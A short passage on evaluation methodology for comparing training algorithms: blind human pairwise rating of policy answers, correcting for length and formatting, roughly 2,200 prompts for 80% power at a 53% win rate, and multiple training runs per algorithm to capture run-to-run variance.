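Finally, human raters should compare the policies' answers directly, without knowing which algorithm produced them, and the analysis should correct for length and formatting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%, a test needs about 2,200 prompts with one vote each. It also needs several training runs per algorithm, because adding prompts does not measure how much results vary between runs.
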